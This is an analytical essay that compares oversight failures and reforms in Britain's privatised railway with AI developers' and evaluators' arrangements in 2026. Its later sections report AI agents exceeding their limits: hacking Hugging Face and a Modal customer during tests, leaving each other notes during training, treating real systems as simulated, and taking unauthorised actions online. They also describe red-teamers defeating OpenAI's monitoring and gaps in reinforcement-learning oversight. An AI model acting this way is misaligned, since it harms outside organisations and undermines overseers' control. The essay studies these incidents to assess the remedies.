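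Much of this list resembles the findings of the later inquiries. At Southall, the companies had no chain of responsibility for keeping Automatic Train Protection switched on. Before Ladbroke Grove, Thames Trains failed to teach a new driver about a notorious signal. At Hatfield, there was a compatibility problem between wheel and rail, and the companies responsible for them had nowhere to discuss it.

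Sir John was less accurate about where inexperience would do most harm. He worried about newcomers, but it was Railtrack, which had taken over British Rail's own track and signals, whose managers could not judge their contractors' work. In Clement's account, he also didn't mention payments for delays or the possibility that the owner would not know the condition of the track. Evans's figures did not show the expected increase in accidents.

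The warning is hard to test because it was conditional. The Commission could have attributed a rise in accidents to inadequate controls and a fall to controls that worked. In February 1996 a minister told Parliament that the government had implemented the Commission's recommendations "in full" (Hansard, 1996), but implementing them did not guarantee strong controls at Railtrack, the largest company. Shortly before the company's flotation that May, The Independent reported that HSE inspectors had found several weaknesses in its management system. For example, one track job had left the line without a signal, and elsewhere people had worked outside the protected area. The HSE had also just ordered Railtrack to improve the track outside Euston station, where a train had derailed in December.

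This is fairly good evidence that experts can predict what kind of oversight will fail when an industry divides. But it is only one case, and a warning is easier to remember if something bad happened afterwards. Officials warn about most large reforms, and nobody keeps a list of the warnings that were not followed by harm.

Smith makes a stronger claim, using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where failures can combine unexpectedly and one failure quickly leads to the next. Smith thinks that privatisation made the railway more like this and so defeated its safety cases, partly because many subcontractors were outside the regulated system. A hosted AI model may fit the theory better than a railway, since a faulty update can reach thousands of products on the same day.

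However, Perrow was explicit that he was describing a property of such systems, not how often they fail. A theory that an accident will happen eventually is compatible with ten safe years or with ten crashes, so it can't support a useful prediction about AI. The Commission gave a more useful warning because it named particular weaknesses that people could check for. A similar prediction for AI might be that deployers will often fail to notice when a new version of a model behaves differently in their product.

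### How strong the premises are

The table covers the four premises as the evidence leaves them.

| Premise | Strength | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Division creates interfaces and scatters knowledge | Strong, but aviation shows that companies can manage the interfaces if they pay for enough oversight | Divided companies know as much about one another's work as departments of a single company do, without extra spending on inspection |
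| 2. Under speed pressure, organisations neglect unpaid work at interfaces | Fairly strong for work that is nobody's job, weak on the effect of speed pressure | Companies check their interfaces just as often when deadlines get tighter |
| 3. Neglected interfaces weaken oversight | Strong where checks share blind spots or the checkers have no power to act | Outside companies regularly find dangers at neglected interfaces and get them fixed in time |
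| 4. AI work is divided and hurried in the same way | Weak for leading developers, stronger for the companies that build on their models | Deployers routinely learn how a new version differs and test it in their own product before using it |

The conclusion is weaker than the first three premises because it also depends on the fourth. The argument supports, at most, a prediction about deployers and others who depend on suppliers they can't inspect. Even for them, "predictably" means only that weak oversight is likely unless somebody pays to prevent it. The prediction would be wrong if, as AI supply chains grew longer and competition increased, the companies in them got faster at noticing and stopping dangers that began with a supplier.

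## What was changed on the railway and what worked

The OECD report notes that by 2008 none of the safety bodies the government created for the privatised railway in 1994 still existed in its original form. Lord Cullen prompted many of the changes. Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reports that the government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations in the second part of his Ladbroke Grove report, published on 20 September 2001.

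| Date | Change | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The railway inspectorate began accepting train operators' safety cases | Railtrack was judging its own customers |
| December 2000 | Railway Safety, a subsidiary of Railtrack, took over the technical standards | Railtrack was writing rules for companies it did business with |
| April 2003 | The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) replaced Railway Safety | The standards body still belonged to the track owner |
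| June 2003 to July 2004 | Network Rail took over maintenance from its contractors | The track owner didn't control the work or know the state of its track |
| End of 2003 | The companies finished fitting the Train Protection and Warning System | A train could pass a red signal without braking |
| October 2005 | The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) opened | The same inspectors investigated accidents and prosecuted companies |
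| April 2006 | The Office of Rail Regulation took over safety regulation | Companies had separate regulators for safety and money |
| 2006 | Companies acquired a wider legal duty to cooperate | Each company could meet its own duties while a shared system stayed switched off |

These changes overlapped, and the government was also spending much more on the railway. The OECD report concludes that nobody can show from the accident figures whether a particular change in regulation helped or hindered safety. For a few of the remedies, there is more specific evidence, such as a fall in the one kind of accident each was meant to prevent.

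### Approvals and standards leave Railtrack

In 2000, inspectors took over the examination of train operators' safety cases from Railtrack. Unlike Railtrack, they sold nothing to the operators. But they now had to examine every operator's safety case as well as Railtrack's, and the inspectorate grew to about 200 staff by 2006.

Moving the technical standards out of Railtrack took two attempts. Railtrack first put its standards staff into Railway Safety, a separate company that it owned. Cullen called this a "half-way house", because one of the companies that had to follow the industry's rules still owned the body that set them. When Railtrack collapsed, Railway Safety passed to Network Rail.

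The whole industry owns RSSB, and its members pay for it. It maintains the standards for both the track owner and the train operators, monitors safety across the network, and manages research, most of which the transport department funded. This arrangement let the industry pay for long-term work that no single contractor had reason to fund. RSSB also hosts committees on shared equipment, including one on vehicles and track, which nobody had a forum to discuss before Hatfield.

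The arrangement follows a principle the OECD report calls co-regulation. Companies write the detailed rules, because they know the work best, and the regulator sets general requirements and checks the results. But the companies may agree on whatever rules are cheapest for all of them, so co-regulation depends on a regulator who can tell when this has happened.

### An investigator that doesn't prosecute

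Under British Rail, the railway inspectorate published about eight accident reports a year. After privatisation it published fewer, and the industry's own inquiries largely took their place. The industry generally kept its inquiry reports private, so a company that had not been involved in an accident might never learn what caused it. The inspectorate also collected evidence for prosecutions, which gave witnesses a reason to say as little as possible.

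RAIB investigates only to prevent further accidents and does not apportion blame. In its first years it investigated about 45 accidents and near misses a year, with about 45 staff. Some of these were small incidents, so the comparison with the inspectorate's eight reports is rough, but RAIB was clearly examining more of the railway's failures in public.

The industry also became better at following up recommendations. The inquiries into Southall and Ladbroke Grove made 200 recommendations, and the Health and Safety Commission closed all but two of them between 2002 and 2005, according to the regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road (ORR, 2021). This was much better than Railtrack's handling of the earlier inquiries into signal SN109.

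However, a recommendation could be closed before it was fully carried out. ORR asked Pam Warren, who survived the Ladbroke Grove crash, to review progress 20 years later. She was impressed by the industry's systems but judged that it had fully completed 179 of the 200 recommendations. ORR replied that the industry had addressed all of them, but acknowledged that the Commission had closed some based on the industry's plans at the time.

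### One regulator and a duty to cooperate

Cullen opposed combining safety and economic regulation because he thought the two functions were "fundamentally different". A regulator responsible only for safety does not have to weigh a speed restriction against a punctuality target. The argument for combining them is that somebody must decide how much safety is worth paying for, and that one body can do this more consistently than two. The government combined the two functions in 2006. It gave no reasons of principle and presented the change as a simplification.

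There is no good evidence that the merger made the railway safer or more dangerous. The combined regulator has been willing to take enforcement action over safety, but a separate one might have done the same or more.

New safety regulations in 2006 introduced a duty to cooperate, which requires track owners and train operators to work together, as far as is reasonable, to keep their shared system safe. The regulations also replaced safety cases with certificates based on each company's safety management system. At Southall, a regulator could have enforced such a duty against the companies that had each looked after their own part of Automatic Train Protection. But the duty doesn't settle who pays for a joint project or which project to choose, and its effect is hard to detect because accidents prevented by cooperation can't be counted.

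### Brakes for trains that pass red signals

The Train Protection and Warning System is simpler than Automatic Train Protection and checks a train's speed only at certain points. Regulations made in 1999 required the track owner and the operators each to install their half of the equipment by the end of 2003, a matter the companies at Southall had left open.

This remedy has the strongest evidence. Drivers passing red signals had been causing about four fatal accidents a decade. At that rate, there would have been about eight between Ladbroke Grove and the end of 2019, but there were none. If the rate had not changed, the probability of having none would be about 1 in 3,000.

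The system doesn't account for all of the improvement, because drivers were already passing fewer red signals. *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* (Smith, 2004) records a 55% fall in red signals passed per train-kilometre between 1994–95 and 2001–02, part of it before the new equipment arrived. But even if other improvements had halved the rate of fatal accidents, the chance of 20 years without one would still have been only about 2%.

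Automatic braking can't help much when the wheels can't grip the rails. In October 2024 a train at Talerddig in Wales slid past its stopping point on slippery rails and hit another train, and a passenger died. That line already had the more advanced European Train Control System, which supervises a train's speed continuously.

The success of the simpler system also weakened the case for the better, European one. ORR decided that it was not reasonably practicable to install the European system solely for train protection, since most of the risk had already gone. It wanted the industry to fit the system as old signalling wore out, but in 2021, two decades after Professor Uff proposed system authorities, the industry still needed to establish a suitable plan for doing so. The law had set a deadline for the simpler system, which the railway had finished installing, but not for the European one.

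### Checking who is on the track

Cullen had heard that the industry kept poor records of contract workers' hours. The industry responded mainly with the Sentinel scheme, under which track workers carry a card showing what they are qualified to do. Each worker has a sponsoring employer who is responsible for them. The cards have been electronic since 2013, so a site manager can scan a worker's card to check their record.

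A card can show that a person has the right training, but not whether the machinery is safe. In February 2004 a runaway trailer killed four track workers at Tebay in Cumbria. The owner of a small plant-hire firm had deliberately disconnected the trailer's brakes.

There is little evidence on how much the cards reduced accidents. Direct employment tackled the same problem more thoroughly for maintenance workers, because an employer that sets all of a person's shifts can see when they last had time to sleep. Network Rail (2003) promised that its takeover of maintenance would end "casualisation". But contractors kept the track renewal work, so thousands of people still needed the cards.

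### Potters Bar and the contracts

After the Hatfield crash, Balfour Beatty lost the contract to maintain the East Coast Main Line, and a rival contractor, Jarvis, took over. In May 2002, points failed at Potters Bar, a few miles south of Hatfield on the same line, killing seven people and injuring 76.

The Independent reported that HSE inspectors blamed "inappropriate adjustment and insufficient maintenance" of the points and thought the probable underlying cause was a failure of management. Several weeks later, the inspectors found that maintenance workers were still not applying good practice to similar points elsewhere. Jarvis denied fault and at one stage suggested sabotage, according to *Jarvis quits track maintenance* (2003). By 2011, when a court fined Network Rail £3 million over the crash, Jarvis had gone into administration and the regulator had dropped its case against the company.

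Two fatal derailments had now happened on the line, under different contractors. The technical faults were different, but both crashes raised doubts about how the track owner supervised the work, and replacing the contractor had not resolved those doubts.

Iain Coucher, Network Rail's deputy chief executive, told Railway Gazette in 2004 what he thought had gone wrong. The original contracts, signed in 1995, covered 35 areas and specified results, such as minutes of delay, rather than the work to be done. British Rail's maintenance systems and most of its engineering records went to the contractors. Railtrack kept few engineers because it expected the contractors to make most of the decisions and monitor themselves.

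The contracts also left a gap between maintaining track and replacing it. British Rail had done heavy repairs to extend the life of old track, but the contracts more or less omitted this work. A contractor on a fixed fee would say that the track was too old to maintain and that Railtrack should renew it. Railtrack, which didn't know the track's condition, would insist that the contractor could still maintain it. Each side saved money by holding its position while the track got older.

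Contract prices fell automatically to deliver a planned saving of 30%. By 1997–98 the contractors were losing money and had already looked for savings in their workforce, which shrank from about 18,000 people at privatisation to about 12,000 by 1999. They later had to replace most of the workers who had left, but Coucher said the industry had lost a great deal of experience.

When Railtrack renegotiated the contracts around 2000, prices rose sharply. In many areas it agreed to pay contractors their costs plus a margin and to bear the penalties for delays itself. Coucher thought this removed the contractors' incentive to control costs or fix faults quickly. By 2003–04 maintenance cost £1.32 billion a year, 50% more in real terms than in 1995–96.

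### Network Rail takes the work back

Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack in October 2002, initially planned to keep contractors in 15 areas and run three areas itself for comparison. The contractors would work under a tighter contract that let Network Rail decide what work to do. The first of the three areas, around Reading, transferred to Network Rail in June 2003.

On 24 October 2003 Network Rail announced that it would take over all maintenance. Jarvis had agreed to give up its contracts two weeks earlier, though Coucher said Network Rail had decided by then. By July 2004 some 16,000 staff, 600 depots and more than 5,000 road vehicles had transferred to Network Rail, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*.

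Network Rail said the change would bring more consistent standards, lower costs and better safety for people working beside the track. The transport secretary, Alistair Darling, told Parliament that the cost of a unit of work had varied by up to 60% between similar parts of the country (Hansard, 2003). Contractors also used different methods, which made the work hard to standardise.

The engineers Thanh, Madelin and colleagues put more weight on safety in their academic paper, *The need for a strategic approach on the railways*. They call the decision a long-overdue recognition that the industry could not abdicate responsibility for safety. They argue that privatisation had encouraged each company to minimise its own costs and had scattered records, data and expertise across the companies.

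The transfer at least brought the expertise back. Companies that lose a contract often keep their best people, but only one person at Reading and 14 of Jarvis's 3,250 maintenance staff chose not to move. Engineers and signalling managers began to work in the same offices. Coucher said that in one area the contractual barriers had fallen away and staff "just get it fixed".

The early results were good. In the 24 weeks to the end of March 2004, delays in the Reading area were 38% lower than a year before, compared with about 20% lower on the rest of the network. Coucher admitted that direct employment did not explain all of the difference. The forecast savings were also large, with annual maintenance costs due to fall to £0.9 billion by 2008–09, but the people making the change set this target.

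Coucher's own account contains some of the best evidence that direct employment was not the only answer. In East Anglia, a contractor was still doing the work under the tighter contract, and he described its performance as "outstanding" and said the condition of the track had really recovered. He saw nothing wrong with outsourcing maintenance if the client specified the work closely and made more of the decisions. A Serco manager who moved to Network Rail said that his old team's three years of effort had finally been producing results when the contract ended.

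The evidence from East Anglia suggests that the most important change was giving the track owner control and information, which it could get either by employing the workers or by writing a better contract. Direct employment lets a manager change the work without renegotiating a contract. But Network Rail ended the comparison before it was clear which approach was better over several years. Tim Collins, the Conservative spokesman, complained in Parliament that no private contractors would be left for comparison.

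### Grayrigg

The hardest test of direct employment came on the evening of 23 February 2007, when an express from London to Glasgow derailed at 95 mph near Grayrigg in Cumbria. One passenger died, and 30 people were seriously injured. As at Potters Bar, the train had run over a defective set of points, but this time Network Rail's own staff had been maintaining them.

Metal stretcher bars hold the two movable rails in a set of points the right distance apart. RAIB's *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008) found that the accident happened only because three separate failures combined. The bolts holding one stretcher bar came undone. Someone had set up the points with a gap of about 8 mm instead of the specified 1.5 mm, so passing wheels began to strike the loosened rail and break the other bars. Finally, a supervisor missed the weekly inspection that should have revealed the damage.

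The supervisor missed the inspection through an ordinary lapse of memory. On the Monday he had agreed to combine a colleague's routine inspection with one of his own the following Sunday, which meant walking further north than usual. By Sunday he had forgotten and stopped before he reached the points, and the train derailed five days later.

Meanwhile, two of Network Rail's inspection trains had recorded signs of the problem. One measured a rail out of position on 12 February, and another took pictures on 21 February that showed missing joints. Neither recording led anyone to check the points in time.

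This is strong evidence that direct employment doesn't guarantee oversight. The supervisor worked for the company that owned the track, and nobody could have saved money by disputing who was responsible for the inspection. The company had both the information and the authority it needed to close the line, but it relied on one person's memory to connect the two.

RAIB also found that Network Rail had no systematic way to study how individual components were performing. The company nonetheless considered the risk low for a design used in about 13,500 sets of movable rails. Its staff did not record when they tightened the bolts, so investigators could not tell whether regular tightening had been hiding a design fault for years. The company already had reason to look closely at such components after the Potters Bar crash five years earlier.

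British Rail had used the design for decades before privatisation, so Network Rail inherited its weakness. Bringing the workforce together restored the staff and records that the contractors had held, but it could not supply knowledge that British Rail had never collected.

The newer safety bodies worked fairly well afterwards. RAIB published its first findings within three days and issued urgent advice before its full report. ORR ordered Network Rail to improve the planning and monitoring of its inspections in December 2007, and issued a second notice about the bolted joints in June 2008. Network Rail checked similar points across the country and found some in earlier stages of the same deterioration.

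### Money, equipment and structure

The number of broken rails began to fall before maintenance workers moved in-house, which helps separate the effect of spending from that of direct employment. Andrew Smith's figures cover the changes up to March 2002, more than a year before Network Rail took over its first maintenance area.

| Measure | 1990s, before privatisation | After privatisation, before Hatfield | After Hatfield, to March 2002 |
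|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rails per train-kilometre (1969 = 100) | 102 | 117 | 80 |
| Passenger deaths per passenger-kilometre (1963 = 100) | 58 | 49 | 26 |
| Score for punctuality and reliability | 87.7% | 91.0% | 81.5% |

Andrew Smith estimates that, after allowing for heavier traffic, broken rails were about 35% less common after Hatfield than they would otherwise have been. Contractors were still doing the maintenance, so the improvement must have come from other changes, such as more frequent inspections and the replacement of worn track. The fall in passenger deaths is much weaker evidence because it covers only two years.

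The improvement was expensive. The industry's annual costs rose by £2.9 billion (47%) in real terms between 1999–2000 and 2001–02. Smith calculates that if the part of this rise he attributes to Hatfield had all been spent on safety, it would have cost about £168 million per death prevented. The industry then valued preventing a death at £3.35 million.

That calculation overstates the price of safety, because much of the money was spent on other things. Train operators' costs made up 42% of the increase. Smith also counts only two years of benefits from new rails, which will last much longer. He suggests that the collapse of Railtrack may have weakened control of costs. But he is probably right that some of the spending was excessive, because managers who feared a manslaughter charge had a strong reason to replace a doubtful rail, whatever the cost.

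Public money paid for much of the work. Darling told Parliament in 2003 that the government was doubling its investment over four years. He said British Rail used to renew about 500 miles of track a year, but this fell to about 300 miles in the run-up to privatisation and 200 afterwards. Collins replied that the industry would soon be consuming more than £5 billion of taxpayers' money a year. Both had party-political reasons for choosing their figures, but they agreed that spending had risen steeply.

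The later accident record doesn't isolate the effect of direct employment either. Badly maintained track had caused two fatal derailments in a decade, at Hatfield and Potters Bar. At that rate, there should have been about three more between the middle of 2004 and the end of 2019, but there was only one, at Grayrigg. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be one or none nearly a fifth of the time by chance. The evidence for automatic braking is far stronger, because the kind of accident it prevented had been more frequent and the number of those accidents fell to zero.

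A crash in 2020 pointed to a weakness in Network Rail's checks on the work it had left with contractors. A train derailed at Carmont in Aberdeenshire, killing three people, after heavy rain washed stones out of a drain onto the line. The contractor Carillion had not built the drain as designed. Investigators found that Network Rail's project team had probably not realised this, and the company had not inspected the upper part of the drain since it was built. As at Hatfield almost 20 years earlier, the track owner had not properly checked a contractor's work.

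Overall, though, the railway had become very safe. ORR said in 2021 that the risk from faulty track was the lowest it had been and that the risk at level crossings had halved in ten years. In 2025 the industry reported that accidents were "broadly consistent with recent years" despite growing passenger traffic, according to the British Safety Council's *Great British Railways reform brings opportunities, but we mustn’t compromise safety*. With a record this good, it will be hard to use the number of crashes to justify any further change in structure.

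### Great British Railways

Network Rail's takeover of maintenance put the ownership and upkeep of the track back in one company, but other companies still ran the trains. The government now plans to bring track and trains together under a public body called Great British Railways. It introduced the Railways Bill to Parliament on 5 November 2025 (ORR, 2025).

The reunion has not happened yet. In October 2026 the Bill was still going through Parliament, and ten of the 14 English operators under contract to the Department for Transport were in public ownership, according to the department's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western Railway is due to follow on 13 December, and the government expects to finish the transfers by the end of 2027. Until Great British Railways exists, the public operators and Network Rail remain separate organisations, though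 the government ultimately owns them all.

Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack at the time of the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield crashes, supports reintegration. He said that the Hatfield crash resulted from fragmentation (*Former Railtrack chief predicts eventual reprivatisation*, Railnews, 2026). Blaming the structure is convenient for a former chief executive, although he also said that Railtrack was accountable and that he had offered his resignation. ORR made a more modest case in 2021, seeing opportunities for better coordination between track managers and train operators.

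The Association of British Commuters' *Railways Bill Briefing 1* (2026) says that the Bill fails to integrate track and trains within Great British Railways, though this had been the main purpose of the reform since 2021. It also says that there is no clear plan for the organisation's design and that the Bill would let the organisation's subsidiaries become partnerships with private companies. If this is right, Great British Railways could have one name and one owner but keep many of the old boundaries inside it.

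It will also leave the trains and the track with different owners. Private companies will still own and lease out most of the passenger trains, and private freight operators will still run on the same track. One organisation will have more power to set the terms for both, but somebody will still have to consider how a new train's suspension affects the rails.

Robbie Owen of the law firm Pinsent Masons fears that a single body controlling track and trains would be "judge and jury" in decisions affecting the whole network. He is worried about fair treatment for competing operators, but Railtrack's power over its customers' safety cases raised a similar problem. The new body, Great British Railways, will at least have outside oversight on safety, because ORR is to remain the safety regulator. In April 2026 it published principles for the safety management system that Great British Railways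 will need.

Corbett's own worry is the new body's funding. He expects ministers to interfere and the Treasury to control its cash from year to year, as it did with British Rail. Darling's figures give this some support, since track renewals had already fallen from 500 miles a year to 300 before privatisation, when the state owned and ran the railway as a single organisation.

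## Comparable remedies for AI

British law required every railway company to fit automatic brakes by the same date. In AI, most of the changes since the break-ins of 2026 are voluntary, so the developers that adopted them can drop them. The table sorts the main measures by the weakness each one addresses.

| Weakness | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibility | Duties on developers under the EU's AI Act | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August |
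| Unclear responsibility | California's suit against OpenAI | Undecided |
| Unclear responsibility | A register tying each AI agent to a responsible person or company | Proposed |
| Lost knowledge and warnings | OpenAI's central rules for responding to incidents | Partly in place, partly promised |
| Lost knowledge and warnings | Anthropic's conditions for outside testers | In place |
| Checkers who depend on the company | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | In place, by agreement with each company |
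| Speed pressure | A joint slowdown by developers | Proposed; a lawsuit says that one already exists and is illegal |
| Failure to learn from accidents | Compulsory reporting of serious incidents | In force in the EU and California, for a narrow range of incidents |
| Failure to learn from accidents | An independent investigator | Proposed |

### Duties along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives different duties to companies at different points in the supply chain. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep its documentation up to date and give it to companies that want to build the model into their own products. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Article 25, which applies later, covers high-risk products such as software for sorting job applications.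 The company behind such a product must agree in writing with its suppliers what information and technical access they will provide.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act is the closest equivalent in AI to the railway companies' duty to cooperate, but it applies to high-risk systems, and an electricity supplier's chat assistant would probably not count as one. Under Article 53, the supplier might learn that a new version of the model follows instructions more closely. It would still have to work out for itself that this change endangered a customer who relies on a breathing machine, because the Act does not specifically make anyone responsible for testing an old instruction with a new model.

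The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Their argument is plausible because the Act exempts research and testing before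 a model reaches the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but neither company had meant these tests to reach the real world. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers begin only after the stage at which these accidents happened.

California has instead sued OpenAI. The suit, filed on 16 November and summarised in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to protect the public, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. A ruling could clarify responsibility more than the fine after Southall did, because it could establish what precautions a developer owes to outsiders during its own tests. But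 the allegation about public statements could also give companies a reason to say less about safety, because a state could sue them over what they say.

Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if not exactly how it would happen. Blycha and colleagues argue that the published incidents have made harm from AI agents foreseeable, because any company that deploys one should now know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Reed and colleagues are less confident that regulators can rely on foresight, because responsibility normally requires both knowledge of a risk and the ability to control it, and unpredictable agents weaken both. A deployer may know that its agent could cause harm and still have no good way to prevent it.

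Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that would tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software would check the agent's authority before each action. The scheme resembles the railway's Sentinel card, which links each track worker to a responsible employer. It took a week to establish who was responsible for the agents on Hugging Face's servers, and a register might have shown this sooner. But those agents were using other people's credentials, and an agent that does this is unlikely to present its own registration. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is limited by outsiders who don't take part, and they leave how well it works in practice to later research.

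### How OpenAI now handles an alert

OpenAI's leaders did not know in July what responders had found in June. The company is now adding rules for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. The rules will list behaviour that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised communication between agents. They will also specify which teams must take part in the response and who can pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI had not yet done much of this when it described the changes in its technical report.

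OpenAI has already expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company aims to notify them within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, on-call staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed good evidence that it was harmless to let it continue.

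OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its own timeline suggests that this would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face but perhaps not everyone else. The agents first reached the internet after the restart at 00:06 on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came about 76 hours later. At 08:30 on 9 July, 44 hours before the leak, agents ran code in a customer's workload on Modal, a cloud platform. A page "more than a day" before the leak might have come too late to prevent the Modal incident.

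Outsiders have also tested the monitoring. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI was using in July, and METR reported in October that the pair had found new vulnerabilities. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This was a serious gap because agents had started leaving each other notes during training. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every such training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A METR researcher found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar exercise in March.

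### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

In the spring of 2026, before its own incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". While protecting the systems it owned, the company had neglected the interface with its suppliers.

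Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, then resumed them on new terms. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to those terms. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester should confirm this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model look for a way out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision, and check that the task is possible, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish. During the test, a monitor that has been given the exercise's limits should alert a person and end any run that exceeds them.

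Testers should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording turned out to be false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction not to go online still applies if somebody leaves a connection open.

These terms make Anthropic a better client, much as Network Rail became one when it began specifying its contractors' work. But the testers still check their own environments, and Anthropic mentions no plan to inspect them. Railtrack had written procedures too, and its contractors often departed from them. Anthropic has published no evidence on whether testers follow the new terms or whether the terms have prevented anything. When it ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests, it found several badly configured environments that models had made use of, though none had led to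 a break-in elsewhere.

Tests that need the internet also can't be run in a sealed environment. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic says that for tests with internet access, it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong.

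### Evaluators inside the companies

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. Testing a model reveals little about whether the company's staff respond to alerts or check their suppliers. An evaluator working inside the company can learn this much more easily. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

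The next table shows how the terms changed during the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first entry, a pilot in which METR assessed risks at several developers.

| Arrangement | Control over publication | Power to redact or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | METR wrote the public report | Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose |
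| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic could redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can redact predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in them |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | The assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

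Evaluators have gained more control over what they publish, but developers can still redact important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which seems broader than a right limited to the predefined categories. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

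Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could intensify the race. But competition then limits what the public can learn about safety, even from an evaluator based inside the company.

METR's earlier review, in October, shows how much an outsider can find with less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training worked well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently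 ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Models keep improving, so it matters why the risk is low. If current models are safe because their abilities are limited, Anthropic can't assume that the next ones will be safe too.

The November work found a similar difference between what Anthropic knew and what it had published. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's internal report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic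 risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't stop the company from training or releasing a model. Railway inspectors could ban trains from the Severn Tunnel until Railtrack repaired it, and Railtrack could not respond by ending their right to inspect. Anthropic compares METR's position with that of resident bank examiners, but examiners can draw on a government regulator's powers.

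*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges wrote the paper a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access. The promise not to veto findings answers part of the criticism, but METR's access still depends on an agreement with the company it is judging.

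Financial dependence is probably a smaller problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR reported commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August, although it accepts model access and tokens from developers for its work.

More authority would not solve every problem, because evaluators have few agreed standards to enforce. After the Grayrigg derailment, investigators could compare the gap in the points with a specified measurement, while Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. Cotra, who was writing in a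 personal capacity, works at the evaluator METR and has little obvious reason to play down what evaluators can verify. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also said that evaluators who use different methods produce results that are hard to compare.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could notice a fault that the two companies share. None of Irregular's customers could have done that. But any blind spot in METR's methods will affect its work at both companies, and an organisation that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

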